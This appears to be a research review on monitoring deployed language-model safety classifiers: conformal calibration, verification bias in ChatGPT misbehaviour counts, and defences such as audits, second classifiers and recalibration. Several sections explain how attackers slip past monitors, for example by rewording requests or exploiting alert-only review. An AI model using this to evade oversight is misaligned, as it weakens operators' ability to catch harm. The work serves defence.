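For privacy reasons, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People who want to misuse the model may prefer some of these options, so the true rates across all use could be higher than the estimates. Reweighting can't correct for this, because the excluded conversations had no chance of being sampled.

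Removing personal details can also affect the labels. OpenAI suspects that this step caused false alarms for fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 estimates, perhaps because a grader without access to a detail the user supplied may label it as the model's invention.

Users' reactions can also reveal misses, including problems that nobody had told a monitor to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to detect and diagnose failures from how people respond. This method can't replace a random sample, because a user may not notice a deceptive answer, and a user who wanted dangerous instructions has no reason to complain about getting them.

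Researchers outside the company generally can't check the labels because, as OpenAI explains on its alignment blog, laboratories usually can't share users' private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues therefore tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more often. Outsiders also can't see the models' full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference was not statistically significant.

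Outsiders can use these forecasts to roughly compare models, but the researchers could only score them against OpenAI's own production rates, which came from OpenAI's grader. Checking those rates independently would require access to a sample of real conversations. An auditor working inside the company could review the sample and publish only the counts for each group. The auditor would also need to draw the sample, because letting the company choose the cases could reintroduce verification bias.

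## What the cases share, and what deliberate attack changes

The table compares the Huntington nowcast with seven of the language-model systems. Most of the base rates come from the data researchers used to fit or test each system, not from live use.

| System | Slow test | Proxy signal | Alarm unit | Base rate | Source of labels | How the threshold was set | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
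| Huntington Beach nowcast (Francy and Darner) | Bacterial culture | Turbidity, waves, rain | Beach day | 17.7% | Culture, a day later | Error counts on past days | None |
| Failure forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Many sampled answers per prompt | Ten highest elicitation scores in a small test | Whole deployment | Forecast by the method | Model's own probabilities, or a key-word check | No alert threshold tested | None |
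| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 10,000 sampled answers | 500 to 1,000 weighted answers from an altered model | Request | Estimated for each request | Judge model | No alerts | Unbiased estimate of how often the judge finds harm |
| High-stakes probe (McKenzie and colleagues) | Label from GPT-4o | Activations of Llama-3.3-70B | One text | 50% | GPT-4o | Scores nearest the median go to a classifier | None |
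| *ProbGuard* | 16 complete answers, judged | Token probabilities at the start of the answer | One answer | Depends on the prompts chosen | Judge model | Best F1 on separate data | None |
| CRC Monitor (Schirmer and colleagues) | Verdict on the complete answer | Verifier's score at each step | Whole answer | 44% in FineHarm | Labelled data sets | Conformal risk control | False-alarm rate, on average |
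| AgentDojo probe (Gao) | Whether the agent obeys the attacker | Activations before the next action | Case with ten attempts | 46% (38 of 82 cases) | Benchmark's outcome check | Rank among harmless scores | False-alarm rate, with 95% confidence |
| ChatGPT misbehaviour counts (Williams and colleagues) | Human review | Grader model | One answer | 0.004% (self-harm) to 0.32% (fabricated facts) | Grader model | Grader's yes-or-no label | None |

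The Huntington nowcast has no formal guarantee, but it has the best evidence about misses, because staff culture the water even on days without an alert. The two monitors with a guaranteed false-alarm rate rely on benchmarks in which every case has a label, but in live use most conversations never get a trusted label. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) calls the resulting failures silent, because a drop in a classifier's accuracy from 95 to 80 percent goes unnoticed until labels arrive.

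Rain also doesn't change in response to an alert, and Chicago's 2012 drought was unrelated to the models it hurt. But someone who wants a harmful answer can change the request after every refusal. Ordinary drift may make a monitor better or worse, whereas an attacker looks only for changes that make it worse. Standard risk control assumes a fixed source of data, and *Performative Risk Control* (2025) extends it to data that change in response to the deployed model.

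### An attack in odds

The evidence in a score can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that score in a harmful case divided by its probability in a harmless one. Multiplying the odds of harm by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a score is 20 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, seeing that score raises the odds that a message is harmful from 1:999 to 20:999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, and the probability is about 17 percent.

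An attacker can raise the base rate by sending more harmful messages. If the operator still assumes 0.1 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, the monitor will assign this score a 2 percent probability of harm instead of 17 percent. An alert threshold of 5 percent is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold, the monitor will fail to raise an alert when it should.

An attacker can also make the score less informative. For an alert, the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches 80 percent of harmful messages and flags 4 percent of harmless ones has a ratio of 20. If attackers send ten times as many harmful messages and word them so that the monitor catches only 20 percent, the new wording lowers the ratio to 5.

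| Per million messages | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught | 800 | 2,000 |
| Missed | 200 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 39,960 | 39,600 |
| All alerts | 40,760 | 41,600 |
| Precision | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Misses rise 40-fold, but the number of alerts rises by only 2 percent and precision more than doubles. An operator who reviews only the alerts would conclude that the monitor had improved.

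### Why the false-alarm limit can survive

The false-alarm rate in this example stays at 4 percent because the attack leaves the harmless messages unchanged. The proofs behind Gao's certificate and the CRC Monitor's guarantee likewise use only the scores of harmless cases, so their limits on false alarms hold even if harmful cases become ten times as common or take a new form.

The detection rate is not protected against deliberate attack. A guaranteed miss rate holds only for harm like that in the calibration set, and an attacker can choose cases that differ from it.

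The false-alarm limit can still fail when harmless cases change, as it did in Gao's AgentDojo test. An attacker could cause such a change by sending harmless messages that look harmful, which would waste reviewers' time. Gao describes the certificates as "marginal, not adversarial", meaning they limit an average and do not account for an attacker.

An average can also hide large failures on a small share of cases. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies groups of language models that can see one another's answers. The researchers calibrated a method so that its sets of candidate answers would contain the right one 90 percent of the time when models answered without peer pressure. When the other models all agreed on a wrong answer, this share fell to 74 percent on the same questions. An attacker who targeted a chosen 10 percent of the questions lowered the share on those questions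 by 40 percentage points, but lowered the overall average by only 4.

### Moving the threshold after each error

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) drop the assumption that past and future cases are alike. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), adjusts after each of its errors. They developed it for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists meant to contain the true value, and tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks. ACI did well on all 12, while a fixed method strayed far from its 90 percent target for at least four, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

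An operator could use the same rule to control misses. Let α be the target miss rate and α_t the current setting. The operator keeps a set of labelled harmful conversations and places the alert threshold so that a share α_t of them score below it. When the next harmful conversation arrives, err_t is 1 if the monitor missed it and 0 if the monitor caught it. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t),

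where γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 and a target of α = 0.1. Starting from α_t = 0.1, a miss gives

0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955.

With 1,000 labelled harmful conversations, about 95 now score below the threshold instead of 100, so the monitor is slightly more sensitive. A caught conversation would instead raise the setting to 0.1005. Nine catches cancel one miss, so the setting is stable when the monitor misses one harmful conversation in ten.

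The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If α_t falls below 0, the monitor flags everything, so it can't miss and α_t has to rise. If α_t goes above 1, the monitor flags nothing and the next miss pushes α_t down. The setting therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T harmful conversations, its total movement is γ × T × (α − average error), and dividing the largest possible movement by γ × T gives

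|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T).

With the values above, the right side is 181/T. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, including one an attacker has chosen. But after 1,000 harmful conversations, it only guarantees a miss rate within 18 percentage points of the target. Getting within 1 point takes 18,100 harmful conversations. If 10 in every million conversations are harmful, the operator would have to find all the harmful ones among 1.8 billion conversations.

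A larger γ needs fewer cases but makes the threshold swing more. At γ = 0.05, about 1,900 harmful conversations are enough, but three misses in a row would take α_t from 0.1 to below 0, where the monitor flags everything. At γ = 0.005, that would take 23 misses in a row. The method keeps the miss rate near its target by giving up control of false alarms. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so the monitor can miss many cases in one week if it catches more later. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that guarantees for changing data generally hold only in the long run, or for a limited number of cases if the operator accepts some deviation from the target.

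ACI also requires err_t for every harmful conversation. If reviewers read only the alerts, they see every catch and no misses, so they always record err_t as 0. After 100 catches, α_t has risen from 10 to 15 percent, making the monitor less sensitive no matter how many harmful conversations it missed. This is verification bias, and here it moves the threshold in the wrong direction as well as distorting the measured detection rate.

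Late labels cause a smaller problem. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) shows that the error bound for a closely related method grows with the longest delay. If labels arrive up to 1,000 cases late, the bound over 10,000 cases widens by about 10 percentage points. For a beach model whose culture results arrive one day late, the bound barely widens. But the threshold can't respond to a new attack during the delay.

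Wang and Simeone also consider an operator who can wait for only a few results at a time and permanently loses the rest. Their method chooses at random which cases to follow and gives more weight to those whose results arrive. With a million cases and a longest delay of 1,000, the error, ignoring constants, is about 3 percent if the operator can follow one case at a time, 0.2 percent with seven, and 0.1 percent if the operator follows every case. The proof for arbitrary delays assumes that the operator knows the longest possible delay, but there is no longest delay when some conversations are never reviewed.

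### Newer guarantees and their assumptions

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), Skalse, Pona and colleagues replace constant feedback with random queries. For each prompt, their method either outputs a set of possible labels or asks for the true label. The operator chooses what share β of the sets should contain the true label, and the method guarantees nearly that share, with a shortfall that shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The adversary may know the classifier and the algorithm but must fix the whole sequence of prompts in advance, an assumption that fails when a user rewrites a request after a refusal.

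Skalse and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts, using one label for safe prompts and 13 for different kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79 percent on ordinary prompts to 59 percent on adversarial rewrites. With β at 75 percent and true labels for about 5 percent of the rewrites, the sets contained the right label for 72 to 78 percent of the rewrites, depending on how many thresholds the method could choose from. At the lower end of this range, the sets listed about three of the 14 labels on average.

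The formal guarantee was much weaker than the result. For a stream of 6,404 prompts and 32 possible thresholds, the guaranteed level is only about 50 percent when β is 75 percent. Bringing it within 1 percentage point of β would require about 105 million prompts, with true labels for about 220,000 of them. The guarantee also covers all prompts together, so if 10 in a million are harmful, the method could get every harmful one wrong and still meet its target.

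*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) also allows adversarial data but assumes that the operator learns the true label whenever the prediction set contains it. Earlier methods for this kind of partial feedback assumed that cases were drawn independently from one distribution.

Another approach assumes a limit on how much the data can change. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a worst-case guarantee for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens it to hold with high confidence for a single calibration set. The simplest such distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. If the harmless cases shift by at most 2 percentage points,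 a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent can rise to at most 3 percent. This bound is useful for harmless traffic, most of which changes slowly. But attackers could replace nearly all of the harmful cases with different ones. The distance would then be close to 100 points, and the guarantee would hold even if the monitor missed every harmful case.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead weights the old cases to resemble the new ones, and its guarantee holds at every moment as calibration data accumulate. The method assumes the operator knows the correct weights. For a new attack, the operator would have to estimate them from the same cases that the monitor misses.

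### How far to trust the detection rate

In tests, attacks by people who could study a fixed monitor have generally gotten past it far more often than stored attacks did.

A calibrated monitor is still worth using, because an uncalibrated one is just as open to attack and its operator doesn't know how many false alarms to expect. Failed attempts also trigger alerts that the operator can act on. Suppose a monitor has a 90 percent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. Someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one past it. If the operator suspends an account at its first alert, only the 10 percent of attackers whose first attempt succeeds get anything from that account. Suspension helps less if accounts are easy to replace, and it's too harsh if most alerts are false.

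Calibrated thresholds can also work in unfamiliar settings. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each type of field in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a message. The researchers calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and tested on the fourth, which has different tools. The violation rate stayed within its 2 percent limit in all 24 combinations of model and task group, while a single fixed threshold met the limit in 14. When an attacker chose the least detectable successful attack from unseen attack families, the violation rate was zero with separate thresholds and 3.6 to 6.5 percent with the single threshold. But this attacker selected from existing attacks and did not design new ones against the monitor.

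The opposing view is that a detection rate describes a particular set of attacks, and that attackers try different ones once the monitor blocks them. An attacker who finds a way past the monitor can share it, so others may need only minutes to defeat a monitor that takes skilled red-teamers many hours. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites earlier studies finding that safety classifiers become less well calibrated under jailbreaks, and that the miss rates of deployed filters rise over months as attacks evolve. It also cites the argument that a low average calibration error does not limit the risk, because the average doesn't show whether the errors fall among the scores that matter.

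Much depends on whether attackers change their methods faster than the operator gets labels. A detection rate measured on stored attacks is reasonable evidence about people who copy known attacks, but weak evidence about skilled attackers, who matter most when a single success could do great damage. The false-alarm rate is a sounder basis for planning, such as deciding how many reviewers to hire, provided the operator keeps checking it on recent harmless traffic.

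### Fresh attacks, audits, second signals and recalibration

**Fresh red-team data** can repair known weaknesses. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing safety classifiers such as LlamaGuard stopped as few as 12 percent of jailbreaks of a kind missing from their training data. The paper's own system, which recognises unfamiliar inputs and learns from them, blocked all the new attacks after a median of two updates, with an F1 score of 85 percent on familiar data. That result doesn't show how it would handle the next kind of attack. As with false alarms, certifying a 10 percent limit on misses takes at least 29 independent cases, and 29 rewordings of one attack are not independent.

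Random audits can reveal attacks that nobody thought to test for, because an attacker can't predict which conversations reviewers will read. In the example with a million messages, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain at least one harmful message about 19 percent of the time before the attack and more than 99.9 percent of the time during it. Reviewing the sample would take about 83 hours at five minutes per message. Audits are much less likely to catch rare attacks. If the monitor misses only 10 harmful messages in a million, the same sample has about a 1 percent chance of containing one.

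**Independent signals** help if different monitors miss different attacks. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 1 percent if their misses were independent, but 10 percent if they missed the same attacks. Leong compared one classifier's scores with those of a second classifier that the attacker had not targeted. The second exposed 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first, and the best alternative exposed 46. But when an attacker with full access to two similar classifiers targeted both, 11 of 20 prompts ended with a low harm score from each. These small samples suggest that a second classifier is useful mainly while attackers are not trying to evade it too.

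Scheduled recalibration, which the USGS does every year, also helped in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. Adding a correction for sample size to the recalibration after a shift lowered the worst violation rate from 2.9 to 0.8 percent. But a yearly schedule works less well against attackers than it does for lakes, because attackers can change their methods within days.

An operator could instead recalibrate when the data appear to change. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests whether incoming prompts could still have come from any of the attack sources in the calibration data. Leong's drift alarm watches the distribution of a classifier's scores and detected 87 percent of changes, after about 40 prompts on average. But in that test, most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. An attack that makes up 1 percent of traffic and changes the number of alerts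 by 2 percent would be much harder to notice. The drift alarm also needs calibrating, since its false-alarm rate on varied, realistic traffic was 5.4 times as high until Leong recalibrated it.

Frequent recalibration also weakens a certificate, because Gao's 95 percent confidence applies to one threshold at a time. If an operator sets a new threshold from fresh data every month, there is up to a 46 percent chance that at least one of the year's 12 thresholds will exceed its false-alarm limit. To keep 95 percent confidence for the whole year with a 5 percent limit, the operator would need at least 107 harmless units each month instead of 59. The new thresholds would still control only false alarms, so restoring the detection rate requires newly labelled harmful cases from audits or red-teaming.
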